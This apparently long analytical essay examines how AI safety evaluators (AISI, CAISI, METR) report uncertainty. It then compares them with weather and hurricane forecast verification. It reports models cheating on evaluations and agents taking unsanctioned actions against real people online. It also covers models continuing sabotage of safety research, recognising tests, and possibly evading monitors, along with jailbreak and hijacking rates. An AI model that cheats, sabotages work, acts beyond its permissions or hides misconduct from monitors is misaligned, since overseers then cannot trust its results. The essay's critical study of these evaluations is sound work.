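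All five models in the study tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. AISI calls its results lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. AISI estimated how often it misses them by running the monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found, but the post does not give the figure.

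Without the figure, readers know only the direction of the error. If a monitor catches a share *s* of the runs with cheating and never raises a false alarm, then

true rate = detected rate / *s*

The table applies this to AISI's results with two assumed values of *s*:

| Model | Detected | True rate if the monitor catches 80% | True rate if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 18% | 28% |
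| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 16% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 11% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 10% | 16% |

If the monitor catches 80% of cheating, the correction for Sol is modest, from 12.6% to about 16%. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475) by the monitor's count, and sampling error alone gives a Wilson interval of about 11% to 18%, so the monitor's misses could matter as much as chance. Missed cheating could affect the ranking of models more than their individual rates. If the monitor caught 90% of the cheating by GPT-5.4 but only half of that by Mythos Preview, the two models' true rates would be practically equal. Catch rates could well differ between models, because the monitor has access to more of some models' reasoning than of others'.

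False alarms make the reported figure too high. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them, but did not publish a false-alarm rate either. At a catch rate of 80%, Sol's true figure would be below 12.6% if the monitor wrongly flagged more than about 3% of honest runs. The reported figure is therefore a lower bound only if missed cases outnumber false alarms. That is likely after the revisions, but readers could have checked it if AISI had published both error rates.

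Asking a model about its conduct cannot replace using a monitor. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of such cases.

The post's subtitle says AISI found cheating in "all of our capability evaluations", which could lead readers to think this included its biology tests. The data support only the narrower description of the study in AISI's list of posts, which refers to "cyber capability evaluations".

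### An assurance about undetected cheating

Before presenting its results, AISI says that "to the best of our knowledge, no model has successfully cheated" in the results it publishes, where "successfully" means without being caught. It bases this on a manual review of transcripts from all its published capability evaluations. AISI promises to return to what the claim can and cannot guarantee, but does so only briefly. It says it can "often" detect cheating by combining manual review with tools such as the monitor, and that these methods may become less effective as models improve.

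Manual review is better evidence against cheating for some results than for others. Undetected cheating inflates a score only when it occurs in a run that counts as a success. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network three times in April. Experts can read three records closely, even very long ones, but they can't read every success in a large set of short tasks as closely. The assurance would be more convincing if AISI had said, for each result, how many successful runs people had read in full.

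An evaluator could also estimate how many cases nobody has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose the monitor finds 60 cheating runs and human reviewers, working separately, find 50, with 40 on both lists. The reviewers found two-thirds of the monitor's cases, which suggests that their 50 are about two-thirds of all cases, for a total of about 75. The two lists together contain 70, which leaves about five undiscovered. This estimate is too low if the reviewers and the monitor tend to miss the same subtle cases, as they probably do. AISI's check against known examples has the same weakness, because examples that people have already found are likely to be the easier ones. An evaluator can reduce the problem by planting difficult cases and counting how many the reviewers miss.

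AISI's *Incident Report* describes a serious incident that occurred in AISI's own testing within a week of the assurance. Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in a cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs and no evidence of resulting harm. General security monitoring detected the incident, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

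AISI acknowledged that it had contributed to this by misconfiguring the instructions in some runs, so that the task seemed impossible within the rules, and by not reconsidering internet access quickly enough as models improved. It reported that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", but could not say how likely it was elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world. AISI was right not to generalise from the 10 runs. Some agents had found and used material that an earlier agent left behind, so the runs were not independent and an ordinary confidence interval would have been misleading.

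AISI's report says the "overwhelming majority" of the 122 runs went as intended, which is too comforting because it combines results from seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in only one run, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

The incident does not show that the assurance about published results was false. But AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour "that may have gone unnoticed", which means it no longer regarded its earlier reviews as conclusive.

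### Tests that models can recognise

Cheating leaves a record that someone can inspect, but a model that behaves well because it recognises a test produces the same record as one that would behave well anyway. This matters most in tests of what a model tends to do, where the absence of misconduct is the reassuring result.

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with research, including safety research. A model that deliberately did this work badly could make its successors more dangerous without anyone noticing. In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported tests of four Anthropic models in 297 simulated scenarios. Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company, and some of the work threatened the model's own continued operation. Automated graders and human reviewers looked for sabotage and found no case in which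 a model started it.

A second test gave each model a record in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. AISI explains that this evidence is less direct, because such a situation may never arise in real use.

All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to. AISI says in the introduction that growing awareness of evaluation is one reason to interpret the results cautiously, and in the results section it calls this an important limitation. The closing discussion is weaker. AISI writes there that the findings are "not sufficient to conclude that models will never undermine safety work", but hardly anyone would conclude that from 297 scenarios. An official wants to know how much less to worry after a clean result, and that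 depends heavily on how often the models take the scenarios for tests.

Suppose a model would sabotage 5% of the tasks it believed to be real, and none that it took for tests. If it took every scenario for real work, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 297 scenarios would be about one in four million, so a clean result would practically rule such a model out. If it recognised 95% of the scenarios as tests, the chance would be about 48%, and the same result would be nearly worthless as evidence. The 5% and 95% figures are invented for illustration. A standard interval for zero cases in 297 would run from zero to about 1.3% in both situations.

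AISI has published much of what a reader would need to judge whether older models recognised its tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured this awareness in two ways. They counted how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and they asked models to tell test records from records of AISI staff using a coding assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model picked out the test in only 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Models did much better on the sabotage scenarios, often pointing out that the situation was unusually sensitive. More convincing simulated tools and users therefore solve only part of the problem, because the high stakes of the task also reveal that it is a test.

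Counts of how often models mention a possible test unprompted also need careful interpretation. When AISI could read the models' reasoning, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but this is partly because AISI could not read its reasoning. Even full access to a model's reasoning would leave some uncertainty. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, and such a model would pass their test.

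Later models have made the counts even harder to interpret. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gives two possible explanations, that Sol notices tests less often or that it notices them without saying so. The first would make Sol's good behaviour more convincing evidence and the second would make it less convincing, but a count of mentions can't distinguish between them.

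METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. METR argued that if OpenAI's monitoring caught overt cheating, it would probably also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. This argument is only moderately persuasive, because catching clumsy misconduct is weak evidence that monitoring would catch careful misconduct. METR acknowledged that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to evade detection. But a better-behaved model would also produce fewer incidents. METR concluded that an ordinary test before release cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

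## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's assessments of Chinese models

METR needed OpenAI's permission to publish some of what it learned about Sol. CAISI is less constrained with most leading Chinese models, because their developers release them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI has tested several of them and compared them with American models. Its best-known finding, published on 1 May, is that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind the frontier "by about 8 months" (CAISI, 2026). Officials can easily remember that figure and repeat it in meetings, but the word "about" is its only indication of uncertainty.

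### How CAISI turns test results into months

CAISI starts from a grid of results, with models down one side and benchmark tasks along the other. It fills the gaps between them with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare pupils and exam questions on one scale. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and

probability that model *i* solves task *j* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

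A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds on every task by e, or about 2.7. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid, which in May covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It then stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds:

ratio of the odds for two models = 10^(difference in points / 400)

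OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 76%.

CAISI converts a gap in points into a lag in months by plotting scores against release dates and fitting one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago the leading American models scored what the Chinese model scores now. CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

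CAISI reports a 95% interval of ±28 points for V4's score, but no interval for its estimate that V4 trails the frontier by "about 8 months". A rough one can be calculated from how fast the frontier was rising. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points and Opus 4.6 scored 999 about six months later, the frontier rose by about 33 points a month. If GPT-5.5 marks the frontier at the time of the test, the rate was closer to 57 points a month. At those rates, 28 points correspond to between half a month and a month. Error in GPT-5's score might widen the margin to slightly over a month either way, so "about 8 months" is fairly precise if only sampling error is counted.

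However, the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the scoring model itself. The model gives each AI system a single ability, which assumes that the same tasks are hard for every system. A system that is strong at mathematics but weak at hacking doesn't fit that assumption, and its score depends on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator includes in the test.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek had published results on benchmarks it chose, and on those V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed V4's estimated lag by six months, several times as much as sampling error could.

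CAISI's results for the nine benchmarks that V4 took show where the difference comes from. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. The last column applies that rule to these nine:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap (points) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 | 20% |
| PortBench (translating software between languages) | 78% | 44% | 34 | 10% |
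| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 | 20% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% | 7 | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 | 10% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 | 10% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 | 7% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 | 7% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 | 7% |

Three benchmarks account for half the weight and most of the gap. Hacking and abstract puzzles count for a fifth each because CAISI had only one benchmark in each domain, while three mathematics benchmarks share a fifth. Weighting the domains equally is defensible, but so are other weightings, and CAISI did not publish the lag under any of those. V4's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used item response theory to infer results for the rest.

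The benchmarks with the large gaps deserve more trust than the others. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the ARC Prize Foundation lets only a few outside parties see the ARC-AGI-2 tasks used here, so a developer can hardly have trained on either. The mathematics tests were public and had become too easy to distinguish well between these models. If V4 does well on public tests and badly on private ones, the most likely explanation is that the public scores overstate its ability. But because PortBench is private, outsiders cannot check whether it is a fair test of programming. As of May, CAISI had promised a full description of it but had not yet published one.

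The sharpest public criticism came from The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which pointed out that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart seemed to show the Chinese models losing ground, whereas Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady gap. The two disagree less than this suggests, because CAISI does not claim in its text that the gap is widening and puts the American lead at "roughly 8 months". They also use different scales, and a steady lag in months becomes a growing gap in points when frontier models improve faster.

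CAISI could answer a charge of cherry-picking because it had committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". It also controlled token budgets and agent software across models, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running DeepSeek V4 properly. These are real safeguards, and DeepSeek offered nothing comparable in its own report, where it chose what to include.

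Committing to a set of benchmarks in advance stops an evaluator from dropping tests with unwelcome results. It doesn't make the set a fair sample of what AI is used for, and an evaluator may already have a good idea of which tests will be hard for a rival's models. CAISI also cited no dated public record of its commitment. The commitment covers the set as a whole but not the chart printed above the commitment, which contrasts the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with those from CAISI's set "on which DeepSeek V4 lags". A reader who looks only at that chart sees one selection made by DeepSeek and another made by CAISI.

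CAISI included both figures, two months and eight months, in its key findings, which many evaluators would not have done. But it attributed the difference to a fault in DeepSeek's testing and never treated it as a reason to doubt its own figure.

Results from July show that the gap between Chinese and American models depends on what is tested. That month, the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese AI lagged by six to 12 months. Kimi K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. Within a week, CAISI and AISI reported that it was well behind those companies' models at hacking. An official needed both results, and neither one measures the overall lag of Chinese AI.

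### "Probably" in the GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report dated 8 July, is more careful than the May page in several ways. For each topic, it sets CAISI's overall judgement and results beside the developer's claims. Its trend chart has a shaded band showing the range of straight lines consistent with the data. It also gives separate lags for overall and cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months, and cyber capabilities similar to those of one from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

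CAISI's main finding is that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI never defines "probably", which could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. Intelligence agencies publish scales for such words to prevent this confusion. Readers have to estimate the probability themselves from CAISI's table, which has scores for both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was ahead on six, but usually by only a point or two. Where both scores have a margin of error, no difference exceeds about 1.3 times its standard error. Given these results, "probably" seems a fair word, nearer to 70% than to 95%.

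CAISI also worded one finding in two ways. In the section on agent security, it wrote that GLM-5.2 is "probably" harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Hijacking means hiding instructions in, say, an email to divert an AI agent from its task. In the executive summary, CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models it tested. This wording is weaker and compares GLM-5.2 with fewer models, so an official who read only the summary would be less confident than one who read the full section. The evidence supports the summary's wording better because, although none of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, CAISI tried attacks tailored to each model on only one kind of task.

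The error bars need just as close a reading. In the bar charts of benchmark scores they show one standard error, and in the trend charts they show 95% intervals. The captions explain this each time. The large table of results in the appendix has a ± after nearly every score and no explanation at all. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 ± 2.9 on the hacking benchmark, which has 285 tasks. The standard error for such a score is

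√(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, so the ± must mean one standard error and the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 45%. In the table that CAISI published in May, the ±28 was a 95% interval. Anyone who put the two tables side by side would misread one of them.

The table lists GPT-5.5's score on a 30-problem mathematics test as 100.0 ± 0.0, although Wilson's method gives a confidence interval of about 89% to 100% for 30 correct answers out of 30. NIST's own statisticians had urged evaluators to disclose the assumptions behind their statistics, and one line under the table would have been enough to do so.

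CAISI discloses some of the effects of its set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a bigger difference than the gap between it and any other model in the table on those tests. CAISI doesn't say whether the other models got the same prompt. It limited each attempt at the hacking tasks to a million "weighted" tokens, a count that gives little weight to text the model rereads. AISI found that models were still improving at 50 million tokens. It counts tokens differently, so this finding doesn't carry over directly, but it does make it likely that CAISI's hacking scores are lower bounds. CAISI applied that term only to its results on safeguards.

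CAISI used the term "lower bound" well in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build a working attack. CAISI tested only what people can get out of the model by prompting. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also alter it so that it stops refusing, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easy misuse is. The executive summary includes the same warning in plain words, where people who read only the summary will see it. A limit on the biology results is harder to find. CAISI explains in a line of the appendix that the test measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

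### A benchmark that its maker had given up

Both reports rely on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark but declared in February 2026 that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. A model might therefore score high from memory or low because of faulty tests. CAISI published its two reports in May and July without mentioning OpenAI's declaration. In both, it noted that its scores on the benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' and attributed the difference to prompts, software and token budgets.

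Keeping SWE-Bench Verified probably had a modest effect on the results, and it may have favoured the Chinese models. GLM-5.2 was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on that benchmark and 36 points behind on PortBench, a private test that no developer can have trained on. If PortBench is the better measure, using the older benchmark made the two models look closer than they are. CAISI seems to have been broadly aware of this, since it called PortBench "uncontaminated" when it disputed Z.ai's claims about programming. It may also have kept the older benchmark so that it could compare new models with earlier ones. That would be a legitimate reason, and CAISI could have stated it in one sentence.

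### No successes in 41 tasks

CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Its overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. NIST explains on its page, in two plain sentences that an official with no statistics can follow, that this is why Kimi K3 has a larger confidence interval than the other models, whose scores rest on more tasks from more areas of hacking.

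Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. It accounts for the small number of tasks, but the scoring model still treats skill at attacking one browser component as a measure of general hacking skill. Kimi K3 could be much better or worse at breaking into an office network than its score suggests, and no interval calculated from ExploitBench would show this.

The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. If its true success rate on tasks of this kind is *p*, the chance of 41 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴¹. Setting that equal to 5% gives

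*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 0.07

Kimi K3's failure on all 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, with one-sided 95% confidence. The result shows beyond reasonable doubt that Kimi K3 is worse at developing these attacks than the leading models, which succeeded about 49% of the time. It is much weaker evidence that Kimi K3 can't develop them at all. A model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 41 tasks about 44% of the time, and an attacker who used it on 200 similar flaws could expect about four successes. CAISI and AISI accurately wrote that the model "failed to develop" such attacks, but they gave no upper limit on its success rate.

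The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, and it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. One success is enough for a lower bound, and they concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. In the next sentence, they listed ways the range is easier than a real network, including the lack of defenders and the deliberately planted route to the target. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview put its main caveat much further from its main claim.

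But this finding is at the bottom of the page. The summary at the top reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and leaves out the completed attack. The comparison matters most to someone following the race with China, but a hospital's security chief would care more that a model anyone could soon download had taken over a weakly defended network without help. All of CAISI's reports on Chinese models emphasize comparison, and a gap of some months is a poor measure of danger if the model that is behind can already do harm.

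The Kimi K3 page has a smaller flaw. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while the GLM-5.2 report, dated two weeks earlier, gave 21.4 ± 0.9. The difference is more than twice the stated margin, and neither document explains it. NIST updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August without listing the changes. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but includes a share valuation from 17 July, so someone must have revised it too.

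### What the Commerce Secretary made of the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced the center's first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025. He said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and that this weakness shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." His statement comes before the list of findings, so most readers will see his conclusion before the evidence.

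The findings support the direction of the claim. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Under a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In simulations, agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

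"Dominates" is a stronger claim than that, and "dangerous and shortsighted" is a judgement about trade and dependence that no benchmark can test. Lutnick expressed no doubt about the method, and the release gave no margin of error for any of these figures. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported that American models had outperformed DeepSeek's "across 19 different benchmarks", leaving out the word "almost".

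In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models lagged in cost as well as performance, because one American model did similar work for 35% less on average. The cost finding no longer held by May 2026, when DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In November a joint congressional report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the performance of Chinese open-weight models as "near-frontier" and named it as one reason why American firms were adopting them. The legislators, who wanted tougher action against Chinese AI, also warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which is a doubt about the method itself.

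CAISI's three assessments of Chinese models from May and July 2026 do not quote Lutnick and read more like technical reports. This change makes it easier to separate what CAISI measured from how the government would like the results to be interpreted.

### Who decides what CAISI publishes

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly over the same months. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

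Formal control of CAISI was also shifting. According to Reuters' summary of a report by The Information, Lutnick had around April invited two White House officials to help run it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. When the plan to place three senior CAISI staff under them became public in October, a White House official attributed it to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

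The allegation that officials blocked reports dates from June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, that the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while it put a new executive order into effect. Cairncross was reportedly one of those who gave the instruction. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirms nor denies the report.

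Members of both parties objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, praising CAISI's work on DeepSeek and asking them to let it publish as far as possible. Budd (2026) also endorsed a role for the National Security Agency. In August the Democrat Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removals and the blocked reports, in a letter released by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). In November the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI from the Associated Press, whose investigation ABC News carried.

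CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the reported instruction, and NIST's list of publications also has a page on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The claim that CAISI stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. A pause covering only reports on American models would fit both the allegation and the published record, but no official has confirmed one. If that is what happened, the public can read about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not CAISI's findings on American ones.

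Khanna raised a more specific gap, which is that CAISI's 2026 assessments of V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain nothing on whether the models repeat misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as American models did. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study such bias and publish the results "as appropriate". The 2026 assessments do not explain the omission, so a reader can't tell whether CAISI stopped running the tests, ran them and found little, or was told to withhold the results.

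## Weather services and forecasts that are checked against outcomes

When CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model, readers had no way to learn how often CAISI is right when it uses that word. A weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. One wet day doesn't show that 30% was wrong, but after several hundred such forecasts, the service and its critics can count how many of those days were wet. If about 30% were, the forecasts were well calibrated. A weather service justifies stating probabilities by keeping and publishing this count.

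### How to score a probability

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the usual score in 1950. Let *f* be the stated probability of rain, and let *o* be 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry. Then

Brier score = mean of (*f* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who forecasts 50% every day always scores 0.25. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the lowest expected score, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, by forecasting 70%. Saying 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30.

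In 1973 another American meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to divide the score into three parts. Sort the days into groups by the probability stated. Let *N* be the number of days in all, *nₖ* the number in group *k*, *fₖ* the probability stated for that group, *rₖ* the share of its days with rain, and *r* the share of all days with rain. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

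reliability = Σ *nₖ*(*fₖ* − *rₖ*)² / *N*

resolution = Σ *nₖ*(*rₖ* − *r*)² / *N*

uncertainty = *r*(1 − *r*)

Reliability measures calibration, and zero is perfect. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, so more of it is better. Uncertainty depends only on the climate, and the forecaster can do nothing about it. Take 20 invented days:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
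|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

It rained on 40% of all the days. Both forecasts were off by ten percentage points, so reliability is 0.01. Resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.24, which gives a Brier score of 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. A forecaster who said 40% every day would have had perfect calibration but no resolution, and a worse score of 0.24. Good calibration therefore shows that rain falls about as often as the forecaster predicts, but not that the forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

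A calibration curve groups days by the stated probability of rain and plots the share of wet days in each group against that probability. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. In the 1970s Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler compared rain forecasts from the National Weather Service's Chicago office with the weather that followed, and found that the points lay close to the diagonal.

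The US National Hurricane Center publishes similar curves every year for a harder problem. Its forecasters estimate, in steps of ten percentage points, how likely each area of disturbed weather over the ocean is to become a tropical cyclone. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 664 such forecasts they made for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%. The seven-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30%. The Center issues these outlooks every six hours, so many of the forecasts concern the same disturbance and together provide less evidence than 664 independent forecasts would.

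These probabilities are subjective, but the Center publishes how earlier ones turned out, so readers can judge how far to trust them. AISI could do the same with its own judgements.

### A cone drawn from past errors

The National Hurricane Center's best-known graphic is the cone drawn ahead of a hurricane on the map. Forecasters predict where the storm's centre will be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Around each predicted position they draw a circle just large enough to have contained two-thirds of the Center's errors over the previous five years for forecasts that far ahead. They then join the circles to form the cone. *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* lists the 2026 radii for the Atlantic, which include 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours, 62 at two days and 200 (370 km) at five days.

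The National Hurricane Center bases the width of its forecast cone on its past errors, not on a theory of the atmosphere, and assumes that it will be about as wrong this season. It pools five years of errors because a single year would be too erratic. The Center's *Forecast Verification* explains that storms in the low-latitude trade winds are easier to predict than those further north, and that the mix changes from year to year. But pooling means that every storm in a season gets a cone built from the same circles, however predictable that storm is.

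The National Hurricane Center publishes its forecast errors in a yearly verification report. In 2025 the average Atlantic track error was 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the Center narrowly missed its two-day track target of 52 nautical miles, with an average error of 53.4. It missed its two-day wind speed target of 10 knots by more, with an average error of 13.7. The report also shows that a Google DeepMind model was more accurate than the official forecast on a matched set of two-day Atlantic forecasts, with an average track error of 41.4 nautical miles against 49.2. Anyone can check the averages by downloading the Center's file of individual errors, which goes back to 1970.

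An average error can rise because the forecasters got worse or because the storms got harder to predict. To tell these apart, the Center compares itself with a simple model that knows the storm's current behaviour and how past storms behaved, but nothing about the present state of the atmosphere:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For two-day track forecasts in 2025, the baseline error was 190.6 nautical miles, so the Center's skill was 72%. For wind speed, the Center's two-day error was 37% above its five-year average, but the baseline's error was 40% above, so most of the deterioration came from storms that were harder to forecast. When an AI evaluator changes its tasks between reports, readers similarly can't tell whether a change in its error came from its methods or from the difficulty of the tasks. A fixed baseline would help them distinguish the two.

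### What readers take the cone to mean

The hurricane forecast cone is built from circles, one for each forecast time, and is designed so that the storm's centre falls outside a given circle about once in three forecasts. Nearly half of the more than 2,800 Floridians in one survey assumed that the cone contained every possible track (Henson, 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*). Better-educated respondents were more likely to misread some features of it. People also mistake the edge of the cone for the edge of the danger, but the cone shows only the likely position of the centre, and a large storm does damage far from there.

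Less than 36 hours before Hurricane Ian struck near Fort Myers in 2022, the official track pointed to Tampa Bay. The storm's centre moved towards the right-hand edge of the forecast cone, and the storm surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. At least 161 people died. Nobody knows how many of them had taken the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger, but Robbie Berg of the National Hurricane Center told Henson that hurricanes leaving the cone were "taking people by surprise".

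The Center changed the graphic in May 2026. The map now shows wind watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast, and the cone has the same shading for all five days, where days four and five used to be stippled (Rhome, 2026, *Service Change Notice 26-27*). The standard cone still uses the two-thirds circles. The Center has also issued an experimental cone that replaces the circles with ellipses, which should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time (National Hurricane Center, *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*). It invited comments on this version until 30 November.

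Going from 67% to 90% would normally make the cone much wider, and people who were inside it year after year without harm might stop paying attention. The Center avoided most of this widening by studying old errors more closely and separating errors of direction from errors of speed. Forecasters make larger errors about a storm's speed than about its direction, especially four or five days ahead, so the new cone is mainly longer.

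### The 49-foot forecast at Grand Forks

The hurricane forecast cone at least shows the margin of error on the map. In 1997 the National Weather Service gave Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, a flood crest forecast with no margin of error.

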